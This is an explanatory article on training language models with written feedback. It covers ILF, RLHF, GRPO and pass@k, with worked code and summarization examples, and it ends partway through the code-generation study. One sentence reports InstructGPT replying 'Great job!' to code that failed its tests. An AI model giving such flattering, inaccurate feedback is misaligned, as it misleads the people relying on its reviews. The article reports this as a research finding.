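# Natural-language feedback as a training signal for language models, with evidence from code generation

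## Scores, demonstrations and written feedback

After a language model's initial training to predict text, developers mostly improve it by giving it examples to copy or by scoring its outputs and training it to score higher. Natural-language feedback is a third training signal, which consists of free text about something the model has produced, such as a note on what is wrong with a program and how to fix it. Much of the research tests the idea on code generation, because unit tests can automatically check whether a program works by running it on known inputs and comparing the results with known answers.

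One small program can carry most of the ideas. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, give the task of adding up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The task description includes a single test: for the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7 the answer is 37. The faulty program is this:

```python
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
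    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
```

It sorts the list and adds the first three entries. On the printed list that makes 7 + 10 + 20 = 37, so the program passes the one test in the task description. On the list −5, 0, 4, 6, 9 it returns −1, and the right answer is 19. The comment on it points out that the code takes the three smallest numbers, not the three smallest positive ones, and adds: "It needs to disregard negatives and 0." The corrected program has one extra line, just before the sort:

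```python
    lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]
```

The comment is a critique, meaning feedback that identifies faults in a particular output. The corrected program is a refinement, meaning an output revised using feedback.

### How training changes a model's probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given everything before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, writes as

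$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The two versions of the program diverge after the first `lst` in the function body, where the faulty one continues with a dot (`.sort()`) and the corrected one with an equals sign. Suppose the model gives the dot a probability of 90% and the equals sign 10%. Then it will begin the faulty version nine times out of ten, and fixing the bug means moving probability from the dot to the equals sign. Researchers call the model under training the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives the probability of each possible action (here, an output) in a given situation (here, the prompt).

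In supervised fine-tuning, developers choose target texts for the model to imitate and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make each token of those texts more likely. With the corrected program as the target, the equals sign becomes more likely, but so does the use of `x` as a loop variable's name. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula, in which a coefficient sets how strongly training raises each token's probability. Under supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every token of every target. Under reinforcement learning, the model writes the texts itself and the coefficient depends on how well each text scored, so it can also be negative and lower a token's probability.

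In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from comparisons. Annotators look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and then gives any output a scalar reward, a single number that grades the whole of it. The policy π trains towards high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

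$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It averages, over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

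The KL divergence is zero when the distributions agree everywhere, and large when P often produces things that Q almost never does. If training shifted the split after `lst` from 90/10 to 50/50, the divergence of the new distribution from the old one at that token would be 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37, so the order matters. The factor β sets how heavily drift is penalized. KL divergence can also serve as a training target. In self-distillation, for example, a model learns to match the predictions it makes when shown extra information such as feedback.

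Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no reward model, because a check supplies the score. Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 as the first models trained successfully this way. For code, the usual check is to run the unit tests and give 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit. If the suite for the example contained only the test printed in the task description, the faulty program would earn a reward of 1 and training would make the bug more common.

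Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is a widely used way to turn such rewards into pushes on tokens. The policy writes a group of outputs for one prompt. Each output then gets an "advantage", its reward compared with the average of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Say the policy makes eight attempts at the example task and one of them filters out the negatives and zero. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the passing program has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failing one about −0.38. Every token in an output has the same advantage, and the line with the filter gets no more credit than the `return`. (The full method also limits how far one batch can move each token, and it subtracts a KL penalty.)

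If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Weak models often fail every attempt at a hard task. CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, the 2022 model that Chen and colleagues trained, produced no correct program in 30 attempts on about 321 of 974 beginner-level Python tasks.

### Measuring success with pass@k

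Studies of code generation usually report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, researchers draw n programs per task, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and average this quantity over the tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The part after the minus sign is the chance that k programs picked from the pool are all failures. With 30 samples of which 3 are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 27/30, or 10%, and pass@10 is about 72%. Computing 1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 instead of using the binomials gives 65%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of the estimator, explains that this shortcut gives results that are too low on average.

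A rise in pass@1 can occur because a model more often writes solutions it could already write occasionally, while a rise in pass@k at large k suggests that it solves tasks it could not solve before. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved its model's accuracy under majority voting on two sets of mathematics problems but did not improve pass@k. It attributes this result to training making correct answers more frequent without adding fundamental ability.

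### What each signal would contain

Suppose the learner has just written the faulty program. Depending on the training method, it might get any of the following.

| Signal | What the learner gets | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail bit | 0 | Where the fault is, and whether there is more than one |
| Comparison | The corrected program is better than the faulty one | The reason, and how much better |
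| Comment | The program must leave out negatives and zero | Code that does it |
| Demonstration | The whole corrected program | Which of its tokens matter |

A score of 0 doesn't indicate whether the error is in the sort, the slice or the sum. A comparison also provides only one bit of information, and if both programs are faulty, the preferred one is still wrong. In RLHF, comparisons affect the policy only through a reward model, which is trained on thousands of them and outputs a single number.

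Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, place written comments between scores and demonstrations, because a comment carries more information than a score and takes less work to produce than a demonstration. The saving in work is hard to see in this example, where the comment is 23 words long and the repair is one line. Chen and colleagues assume that it appears in larger jobs, since repairing a program may also involve restructuring it, reading documentation and running tests, while a comment only has to describe the fault and the remedy. This assumption seems plausible for long programs, but it will not hold for every bug.

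One could also convert the comment into a score, but this would lose much of its content. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that mixed feedback has no obvious numerical value. If a reviewer writes that a program sorts and adds correctly but doesn't handle zero, it is unclear whether the score should be 0.4 or 0.8, and either number would leave out the useful detail that the problem is with zero.

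### Where feedback comes from and where it goes

People, models and ordinary software can all supply written feedback. Human-written feedback, as in the example, takes an expert's time. Model-written feedback costs far less, but its quality depends on the model. Chen and colleagues found that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, sometimes answered "Great job!" to code that had failed its tests. Machine-generated feedback comes from tools such as interpreters and compilers. It reliably shows what happened when the program ran, but often not why. For the list −5, 0, 4, 6, 9, a test could show that the expected result was 19 and the actual result was −1, but not that the programmer had overlooked the word "positive".

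The simplest way to use written feedback is to put it in the prompt and let the model try again. If the second attempt is right, the user has a working program, but the model's weights haven't changed, so the next person who sets the same task without the feedback will probably get the same bug. To prevent that, training has to make the model likely to produce the corrected program from the task description alone. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), developed by Chen and colleagues, does this by fine-tuning the model on refinements that pass the tests.

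The distinction matters less for machine-generated feedback, because a coding model in use can often run its program and read the error message. Human comments are rarely available during use. Song and colleagues found that simply rewarding both the first attempt and the attempt after feedback in reinforcement learning made the model better at using feedback but hardly improved its first attempts.

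Feedback can also reveal too much of the solution. *LANPO* (2025), which presents a method for combining written feedback with numerical rewards, reports a preliminary study in which language feedback raised accuracy when the model had it while answering, but caused problems in training. When the feedback revealed the reference solution, accuracy on the training problems rose and the model tended to memorise the leaked answers. In the example, a comment consisting of the finished line of code would carry the same risk.

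### The information argument and its limits

The main argument for written feedback is that it can carry more information than a pass/fail reward. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that k pass/fail rewards for a prompt carry at most k bits. The rewards reach that maximum only when passing and failing are equally likely. Each attempt yields about 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 10%, about 0.08 at 1%, and none at zero. GRPO has the same problem when every attempt in a group fails. A written comment can carry information even if the model never succeeds.

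Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) state this intuition mathematically in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In their example, a learner has to find a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps, choosing each step from |S| possibilities. They measure difficulty as, roughly, the length of the longest series of attempts in which each attempt's reward is still uncertain after feedback on all the earlier ones. The last column below shows the difficulty for L = 5 and |S| = 10, ignoring constant factors.

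| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows as | With 5 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is correct | \|S\|^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | \|S\| × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| All the correct steps | constant | 1 |

With only an overall verdict, the learner may have to try every combination. If the feedback also shows where the first mistake is, the learner can settle the steps one at a time, with at most ten tries for each. If it includes the correction too, the learner needs only one try per step. The comment on the example program counts as a correction, since it identifies the fault and gives the fix. Xu and colleagues also prove that, by their measure, learning from feedback is no harder than learning from reward whenever the feedback lets the learner distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards.

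These results hold only if the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average it fits the truth at least as well as any rival hypothesis, and the learner can work out which hypotheses the feedback rules out. If the feedback is random text, the difficulty is infinite. The learner in the theory also eliminates hypotheses within a prompt rather than changing weights, so the exponential gap is a reason to expect gains from training on feedback but does not predict their size.

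A training signal with more bits is not always better. Morris and colleagues argue that only some of the many bits in a demonstration matter to the task and that supervised fine-tuning cannot separate them from the rest, whereas the few bits in a reward are all relevant. They trained the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics word problems while letting only 13 parameters change. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83%. The experiment tested how much a model can learn through a very small update and did not include written feedback, but a comment is also text and presumably contains irrelevant detail too.

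Chen and colleagues tested whether a model was using the content of comments. They gave CodeGen-Mono 6.1B faulty programs with human comments and asked for repairs, then shuffled the comments so that programs came with comments about other code. Pass@10 fell from 13.8% to 4.0%. The correct comments clearly helped, but even with them all ten attempts failed about 86% of the time, so this model could seldom act on good feedback. A copy they fine-tuned to make repairs did much better, though its success rate fell as comments addressed more bugs.

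## The first training methods, 2016 to 2023

The first systems to train on written feedback were dialogue programs, and the feedback was whatever people replied when a program got something wrong. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) built ten versions of this exchange between a learner and a scripted teacher, using questions about films and short generated stories. In some versions the teacher only told the learner that an answer was wrong, while in others it added a hint or gave the right answer. Most versions also had a reward, a signal outside the text that marked correct answers.

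Weston compared two ways of learning from these exchanges. Reward-based imitation trains the model to repeat the answers that earned a reward and ignores the teacher's written replies. Forward prediction trains the model to predict the teacher's reply from the question and the learner's answer. Predicting whether the teacher will reply "correct" or "no, the answer is Timothy Dalton" requires some information about the right answer, so training the model to predict replies also trains it to answer. After training, Weston removed the layers that predicted the reply, which left a network that answered questions directly.

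The table gives accuracy on the film questions when only 1% of the learner's answers in the training data were right.

| Teacher's reply to a wrong answer | Reward-based imitation | Forward prediction | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that it is wrong | 26% | 24% | 34% |
| Adds a hint | 28% | 42% | 32% |
| Gives the right answer | 27% | 58% | 62% |

Reward-based imitation learned little because it had so few correct answers to copy, and richer replies from the teacher did not help it. Forward prediction improved a lot with richer replies. It also worked when the teacher gave no rewards, reaching 58%, compared with 21% for reward-based imitation. A model trained on an expert's answers reached 80%.

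These conditions were easy for forward prediction because the teacher's sentences came from a few templates and the learner's wrong answers were spread evenly over the possibilities. On the story questions, with a teacher that said only right or wrong, accuracy fell from 93% to 68% when Weston made half of the wrong answers the same word.

In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) tested the idea with people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They trained a model on 1,000 film questions with known answers, then collected people's written replies to its answers on 10,000 more. Training on the first 1,000 questions alone gave an accuracy of 33.3%. Adding a reward for each correct answer among the 10,000 raised it to 37.5%, adding the written replies instead raised it to 43.1%, and adding both raised it to 44.1%. The written replies helped more than the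 reward here, though many of them contained the right answer.

Li and colleagues also found that forward prediction could fail when a model trained on its own answers. In a simulation with six rounds of training, accuracy was 99%, 96%, 100%, 30%, 100% and 29%. Once the model was nearly always right, the teacher's replies were nearly all praise, and the model learned to predict the same reply every time. Balancing the kinds of reply in the training data fixed this.

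*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to open-ended chat. The chatbot estimated users' satisfaction from their messages. When a user seemed dissatisfied, it asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and then trained on predicting the user's answer. Adding 60,000 of these answers to 20,000 ordinary training examples raised the chatbot's accuracy from 30.3% to 37.8% at picking the right reply out of 20. With 131,000 ordinary examples, the gain shrank to about one percentage point. In a sample of 200 answers, about three quarters included a reply the chatbot could have used verbatim, which makes them closer to demonstrations than to critiques.

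All three systems chose their output from a list of candidates, so they could learn to rank a candidate higher but couldn't use a comment such as "tell me why your mom is baking bread" to write a better reply. Adding a chatbot's own replies as training targets also lowered its accuracy, from 30.3% to 22.7% in Hancock and colleagues' experiment, even when they used only replies that seemed to satisfy the user.

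### Rewriting outputs from comments

Large language models could revise a draft in response to a comment. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used this ability to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to summarize Reddit posts. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 (further trained to follow instructions) summarized 100 posts. The researchers wrote a comment on each summary, and the same model used the comment to write 20 refinements of the summary. They converted the comment and the refinements into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and chose the refinement whose embedding was closest to the comment's. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on the 100 chosen refinements.

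On 100 new posts, evaluators preferred the resulting model's summary to the Reddit user's own 51% of the time, counting ties as half. The rate was 35% for the instruction-tuned model and 44% for a copy of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrefined first drafts. This is weak evidence that 100 comments are enough for human-level summarization, because the standard errors were about five points, the researchers who wrote the comments also judged the summaries, and the Reddit users' summaries were a weak baseline. When the team later paid annotators to write summaries, evaluators preferred those to the Reddit users' versions 72% of the time.

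### The ILF algorithm

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, turned this procedure into ILF, gave it a mathematical justification and tested it with 5,000 comments. ILF begins with a context *c*, such as a Reddit post, and an output *x₀* that a model has written for it. A person writes feedback *f* on that output. Three steps follow:

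1. A refinement model reads the context, the output and the feedback, and writes several refinements.
2. A scoring function *R* rates the refinements, and the highest-rated one becomes the target.
3. Supervised fine-tuning makes the target more likely given the context alone.

The cycle can then start again with comments on the new model's outputs.

On the new data, the 2022 method of choosing the refinements whose embeddings were closest to the comment no longer did better than choosing at random. This was probably because the hired annotators wrote more varied comments than the researchers had. The researchers' comments had often described what the improved text should contain, so they resembled that text. In 2023 the researchers instead asked the instruction-tuned model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the new text incorporates the feedback. *R* is the probability of "Yes" divided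 by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", averaged over five wordings of the question.

Step 1 requires a model that can act on a comment. To test whether models could, Scheurer and colleagues generated sentences containing up to ten insults and told models to remove one, two or three specific insults and change nothing else. An answer counted only if it matched the correct sentence exactly.

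| Approximate size | GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.8% |

The researchers concluded that only the largest models could use feedback, and used only those from then on. Size had a strong effect in this family of models, but the test included no models between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and exact matching gave no credit for a sentence with one mistake. The ability may therefore have grown more gradually with size than it appears to have. Even the largest model failed at a simple edit more than 60% of the time. Fine-tuning can also improve refinements, as it did with Chen and colleagues' much smaller code model.

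### Deriving the training target

Scheurer and colleagues start from the distribution they would like the model to have, in which better outputs are exponentially more likely:

$$p^*_c(x_1) \propto \exp\left(\beta R(x_1 \mid c)\right)$$

Here *x₁* is a possible output and β sets how sharply the distribution favours high rewards. If one summary's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, it is 2.7 times as likely when β is 10 and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 100. (In the RLHF objective, β has the opposite effect, because it multiplies the KL penalty.)

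Training should bring the policy π close to this target, as measured by the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_c \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_{x_1} p^*_c(x_1)\log p^*_c(x_1) - \sum_{x_1} p^*_c(x_1)\log \pi_\theta(x_1 \mid c)$$

The first sum doesn't depend on the model's weights θ, so only the second matters. Minimising it, averaged over contexts, means minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\sum_{x_1} p^*_c(x_1)\,\log \pi_\theta(x_1 \mid c)$$

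This is supervised fine-tuning on every possible text, with each text weighted by its probability under the target distribution. The sum over all texts is intractable, and the target cannot be sampled because it is defined only through the rewards of all possible texts.

Importance sampling gets around the problem. It draws samples from a different distribution *q*, called the proposal, and corrects for the difference by giving each sample the weight *p\*/q*. A text that the proposal produces twice as often as the target would gets half the weight. The estimate is most reliable when the proposal resembles the target, so the proposal should produce good texts often. In ILF it consists of writing a draft, getting a comment and writing a refinement:

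$$q_c(x_1) = \sum_{x_0,\,f} \pi_\psi(x_1 \mid x_0, f)\; p(f \mid x_0)\; \pi_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$$

The three factors are the probabilities of the refinement, the comment and the draft. In this derivation, feedback affects which outputs the algorithm samples but not which outputs count as good. With exact weights and unlimited samples, a proposal distribution without comments would give the same model, as long as it could produce the same texts. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), a journal article that combines the summarization and code studies, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues acknowledge that the final objective is equivalent to supervised learning on the best refinements and that feedback simply makes those refinements easier to get.

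### Two simplifications

The exact weights are out of reach. Computing *q* for one refinement would mean adding up every draft and every comment that might have led to it. Scheurer and colleagues therefore treat *q* as the same for all refinements, on the grounds that high-quality feedback makes them all about equally good. The weights then depend only on the reward:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\beta R_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta R_j)}$$

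This removes the correction for the refinement model's tendencies. Suppose the model writes bland summaries ten times as often as lively ones, and both kinds earn the same reward. Exact weights would count each lively summary ten times as heavily, making the two kinds equally likely. Treating *q* as constant leaves the bland ones ten times as likely, so the target is effectively *q* × exp(β*R*) instead of exp(β*R*).

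Leaving out the correction may be an improvement. Under the original target, a text's probability depends only on *R*, so a strange text that happened to get a high rating would be as likely as a good summary with the same rating. A refinement model rarely writes such strange texts, and without the correction they stay rare.

The second simplification is to let β go to infinity. Say that three refinements have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. At β = 10 their weights are about 72%, 27% and 1%. As β grows, the first one's weight approaches 100%, and the loss reduces to

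$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\log \pi_\theta(x_1^* \mid c)$$

where *x₁\** is the highest-rated refinement. This is fine-tuning on one target text per context. It discards the second refinement, which was nearly as good, and it makes the result depend on small differences in the ratings even though the model that gives them is fallible.

Keeping only one refinement per post also weakens one of the arguments for ILF. Scheurer and colleagues say that ILF produces a varied set of good outputs, whereas reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest reward. The target distribution with a moderate β would produce that variety, but with only one refinement per post, nothing in the loss encourages varied outputs for the same post. The two simplifications are also hard to reconcile, because if the refinements really were equally good, there would be no point in choosing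 among them.

### ILF and RLHF as Bayesian inference

The derivation connects ILF to an earlier result about RLHF. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a policy trained only to maximise reward would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or share it among several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even with a perfect reward function. The KL penalty in RLHF prevents it. With the penalty, the best possible policy is

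$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\left(r(x)/\beta\right)$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior, meaning the prior updated on the evidence.

ILF's target has the exponential of the reward but no prior. Scheurer and colleagues add a prior in a second derivation, which treats "this output is high quality" as an observed event and alternates between two steps. The first step uses comments and ratings to shift the proposal towards outputs that would make the event likely. The second fine-tunes the model on samples from the proposal. In this version, the proposal is the refinement model's distribution multiplied by the exponential of the reward. It has the same form as the RLHF posterior, with refinements in place of the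 original model's outputs. The first derivation also reduces to this distribution when *q* is constant.

The methods still differ in the direction of the KL divergence they minimise. RLHF minimises the divergence of the policy from its target, which mainly penalises outputs that the target makes unlikely. Supervised methods such as ILF minimise the divergence of the target from the policy, which penalises the policy for missing outputs that the target makes likely. The Bayesian account therefore shows that the two methods have related aims, but experiments are needed to show whether comments are a better source of evidence than comparisons.

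### The summarization study

Scheurer and colleagues hired annotators through the data-labelling company Surge AI to write the 5,000 comments. For each Reddit post, an annotator chose the better of two summaries by the instruction-tuned model, commented on the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The same posts therefore supplied comparisons, feedback and demonstrations. Data collection and the human evaluations together cost $40,000. Most comments (77%) were about information the summary had left out.

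The annotators took about 62 seconds on average to make a comparison, 183 seconds to write a comment and 196 seconds to write an ideal summary. Comments were only 13 seconds faster to write than ideal summaries in this task, although they are supposed to take less work than demonstrations. At those speeds, collecting 5,000 of each would take about 85 hours for comparisons, 253 hours for comments and 272 hours for ideal summaries.

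The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 5,000 refinements, 5,000 ideal summaries or 5,000 first drafts. Evaluators compared the models' summaries of 698 new posts with summaries written by the annotators. A second evaluation included other methods, such as best-of-64 sampling, in which a model writes 64 summaries and a reward model picks one.

| Method | Win rate against human summaries | Second evaluation |
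|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% | – |
| Fine-tuning on first drafts | 27.3% | – |
| Fine-tuning on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| ILF | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Best-of-64 from the instruction-tuned model | – | 45.1% |
| ILF plus best-of-64 | – | 50.8% |

ILF's lead over fine-tuning on human summaries was 2.4 points in the first evaluation and 0.6 in the second. With standard errors between 1.6 and 1.9 points, these leads are too small to establish that refinements are the better training material. The refinements still did as well as the human summaries, even though the human summaries were clearly better texts. Scheurer and colleagues think the refinements were easier to learn from. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3 assigned them higher probability, with an average loss of 1.37 against 1.61 for the human summaries. A model may learn more from fairly good examples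 that it can imitate than from excellent ones beyond its ability.

Fine-tuning on first drafts, without any comments, reached 27.3%. Commenting, refining and selecting together added four percentage points.

### How much the comments contributed

Before any fine-tuning, Scheurer and colleagues had evaluators compare different kinds of refinements with the first drafts. Refinements only as good as the drafts would win 50% of the time.

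| Refinement | 2022 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| With feedback | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| With feedback, best one selected | 67.0% | 69.1% |

In 2023, telling the model to improve its summary without giving it feedback produced about half of the total gain. Adding a comment contributed another 4.5 points, and selection contributed 5.2. Comments mattered more in 2022, when refinement without feedback produced no gain and the comment added about ten points. The effects of comments and selection can't be fully separated, because the selection step also used the comments.

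In 2023, evaluators tested more directly whether the model used the comments, by checking whether each refinement addressed the comment's most important point. Refinements written without feedback did so 30.8% of the time, by chance or good judgement, compared with 49.6% of those written with feedback and 57.4% of selected ones. The comments changed what the model wrote, even if their effect on overall quality was modest.

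Selecting the longest refinement beat choosing one at random 65% of the time, compared with 56% for selecting with the yes-or-no questions. Evaluators evidently preferred longer summaries, perhaps because the most common fault was missing information, so some of the differences between methods may be due to length.

The study's baselines did not include a model fine-tuned on refinements made without feedback. Comparing such a model with the one fine-tuned on refinements made with feedback would best isolate the value of the comments. The results show that comments improve refinements and that fine-tuning on refinements helps, but not how much worse the final model would have been without the 253 hours of commenting.

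### Why 100 comments were not enough

With 100 comments instead of 5,000, ILF produced summaries that beat human summaries in only 19.6% of comparisons. The instruction-tuned model won 22.5% without further training, so ILF had made the model worse. In 2022, by contrast, 100 comments had produced a large improvement.

Scheurer and colleagues list many differences between the studies that could explain this. The 2022 comments came from the researchers, who aimed to say how each summary should change. The 2023 annotators had more freedom, and some of their comments may have been harder to act on. The evaluators in 2023 were independent and judged nearly seven times as many posts. The prompts, the training settings and the way of selecting refinements also changed. Because these changes happened together, we can't tell which one mattered. The better human summaries in 2023 explain why all the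 win rates fell, but not why ILF dropped below the baseline.

Part of the difficulty was that ILF started with a weaker model. OpenAI didn't let customers fine-tune the instruction-tuned model, so the researchers had to train the original GPT-3, which in 2022 had won 19% of its comparisons, against 35% for the instruction-tuned model. From a hundred examples, it had to learn to summarize on request before it could learn anything about quality. Fine-tuning on 100 first drafts also gave 19.6%, which suggests that at this scale the content of the comments made no difference. But the handicap was the same in 2022, so it doesn't explain the reversal.

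### Reward models and repeated rounds

Best-of-64 sampling beat ILF by nine points, using comparisons that took a third as long to collect as the comments. The reward model was a separate 13-billion-parameter network trained on the 5,000 comparisons, and it matched human judgements of which of two summaries was better 73% of the time. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* (2023), a post explaining the two ILF papers, attributes the result to the extra computation best-of-64 uses when generating summaries. It generates 64 summaries for every request and keeps one, while a model trained with ILF generates only one. Best-of-64 also used the instruction-tuned model, which was a better starting point than the one available to ILF, and its reward model was trained on the same kind of judgement that the evaluators made.

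Using the reward model to choose among 64 summaries from the ILF model gave 50.8%, level with the human writers. Scheurer and colleagues infer that comments and comparisons provide different information about human preferences. They may be right, but any improvement in the summarizing model should give the reward model better summaries to choose from. Repeating the selection with a model fine-tuned on the human summaries would have helped test this, since that model was about as good as the ILF model on its own.

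Developers can also keep using a reward model after human annotation ends, while ILF needs a new comment for every output it refines. The post suggests training models to write the comments, an approach Anthropic had already begun to use in Constitutional AI. It also says that the two papers did not demonstrate greater sample efficiency (more improvement per example), though the 2024 article claims this advantage over training on demonstrations alone.

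The researchers hoped that repeated rounds of ILF would close the gap with best-of-64, and they ran a small test with 100 comments per round. Models trained for two rounds won 49.4% of comparisons against models trained on the same total number of first-round refinements, and models trained for three rounds won 50.9%, so collecting comments on the newer models' outputs brought no clear benefit. When they trained the original GPT-3 on the refinements from all three rounds together, it won 55.6%. They suspect that a model trained in stages forgets some of what it learned earlier, but the original GPT-3 trained on the combined refinements from two rounds won only 48.9%, which they could not explain.

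## The 2023 code-generation experiment

Code generation is a stricter test of ILF than summarization, because unit tests replace human judges. When Chen and colleagues applied ILF to code in 2023, there was already evidence that written hints could help a code model during use.

In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Austin, Odena and colleagues asked people to help a model with 50 short Python problems. Each person could send up to four one-sentence hints, which could mention variable names but not contain large pieces of code. The model solved 30% of the problems alone, 55% after one hint and over 65% after four. One hint helped more than giving the model five attempts. The hints also helped the model solve ten problems that it couldn't solve at all without them.

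Some hints supplied requirements missing from the task description. One description called for the most common words in a dictionary, but the test cases required exactly four, in descending order of frequency. The model had those test cases in its prompt and still missed the requirement, so a person had to read the tests and explain it. Other hints pointed out a missing import, which the model typically fixed in one turn. It rarely managed to go back to an earlier version when asked, and it lost track of the conversation more often as it got longer.

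Chen and colleagues also cite two papers from 2022 that are less directly relevant. *CodeGen* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the family of models that includes CodeGen-Mono 6.1B. On 115 problems, these models did better when the user gave a specification in several steps rather than all at once. The researchers had written the steps in advance, so none of them responded to a model's mistake.

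The other paper is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic. Chen and colleagues describe it as using written feedback within RLHF and finding that this helped code no more than prompting did. But in its code experiment, Anthropic applied ordinary RLHF to models fine-tuned on Python, using human judgements of conversations that contained almost no code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, this training made small models worse and large ones modestly better. Putting a couple of code examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better still. The experiment tested whether RLHF on conversation damages coding ability, so it provides little evidence about the effect of written feedback on programs.

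### From 974 tasks to 78 training examples

Chen and colleagues chose CodeGen-Mono 6.1B because its weights were public, they could fine-tune it on a single server, and it performed nearly as well as the 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's code model. Nijkamp and colleagues had measured pass@1 on HumanEval at 26.1% for CodeGen-Mono and 28.8% for Codex.

The tasks came from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), the benchmark that Austin and colleagues had used. Each of its 974 tasks has a short description, a reference solution and three unit tests. Chen and colleagues put one test in the prompt to show the expected input and output, and kept the other two to check the programs.

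The original model wrote 30 programs for each task, and 31% of the programs passed. ILF used tasks from the roughly one third of MBPP where all 30 programs had failed. The final test used all the tasks in its range, including those the model could already solve.

| MBPP task numbers | Tasks used | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 11–110 | All 100 | Final test |
| 111–310 | 44 that the model had failed | Training a refinement model |
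| 311–974 | 128 that the model had failed | Producing refinements for the final training |

Annotators from Surge AI saw the description, all three tests and up to ten of the model's failed programs. They picked a program that looked easy to fix and wrote one to four sentences on what was wrong and how to correct it. They were told not to include entire lines of code, which reduces the risk that a comment gives away the answer. The annotators then repaired the program with as few edits as possible. If every program needed extensive changes, they could skip the task.

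The researchers kept a sample if the repair passed all the tests and changed less than about half of the program, and if they judged the comment correct. This left 195 samples from about 321 failed tasks. The table includes 172 of these samples, and the other 23 probably belong to the test range, since the researchers collected annotations for every range. The filtering removed about 40% of the failed tasks before training, probably including many of the hardest.

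The researchers made the refinement model by fine-tuning a copy of CodeGen-Mono on the 44 samples. They trained it to produce the human repair from the task, the faulty program and the comment. The model then generated 30 refinements for each of the 128 tasks.

| Repairing failed programs | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with one worked example in the prompt | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| Refinement model, after training on 44 repairs | 19% | 47% |

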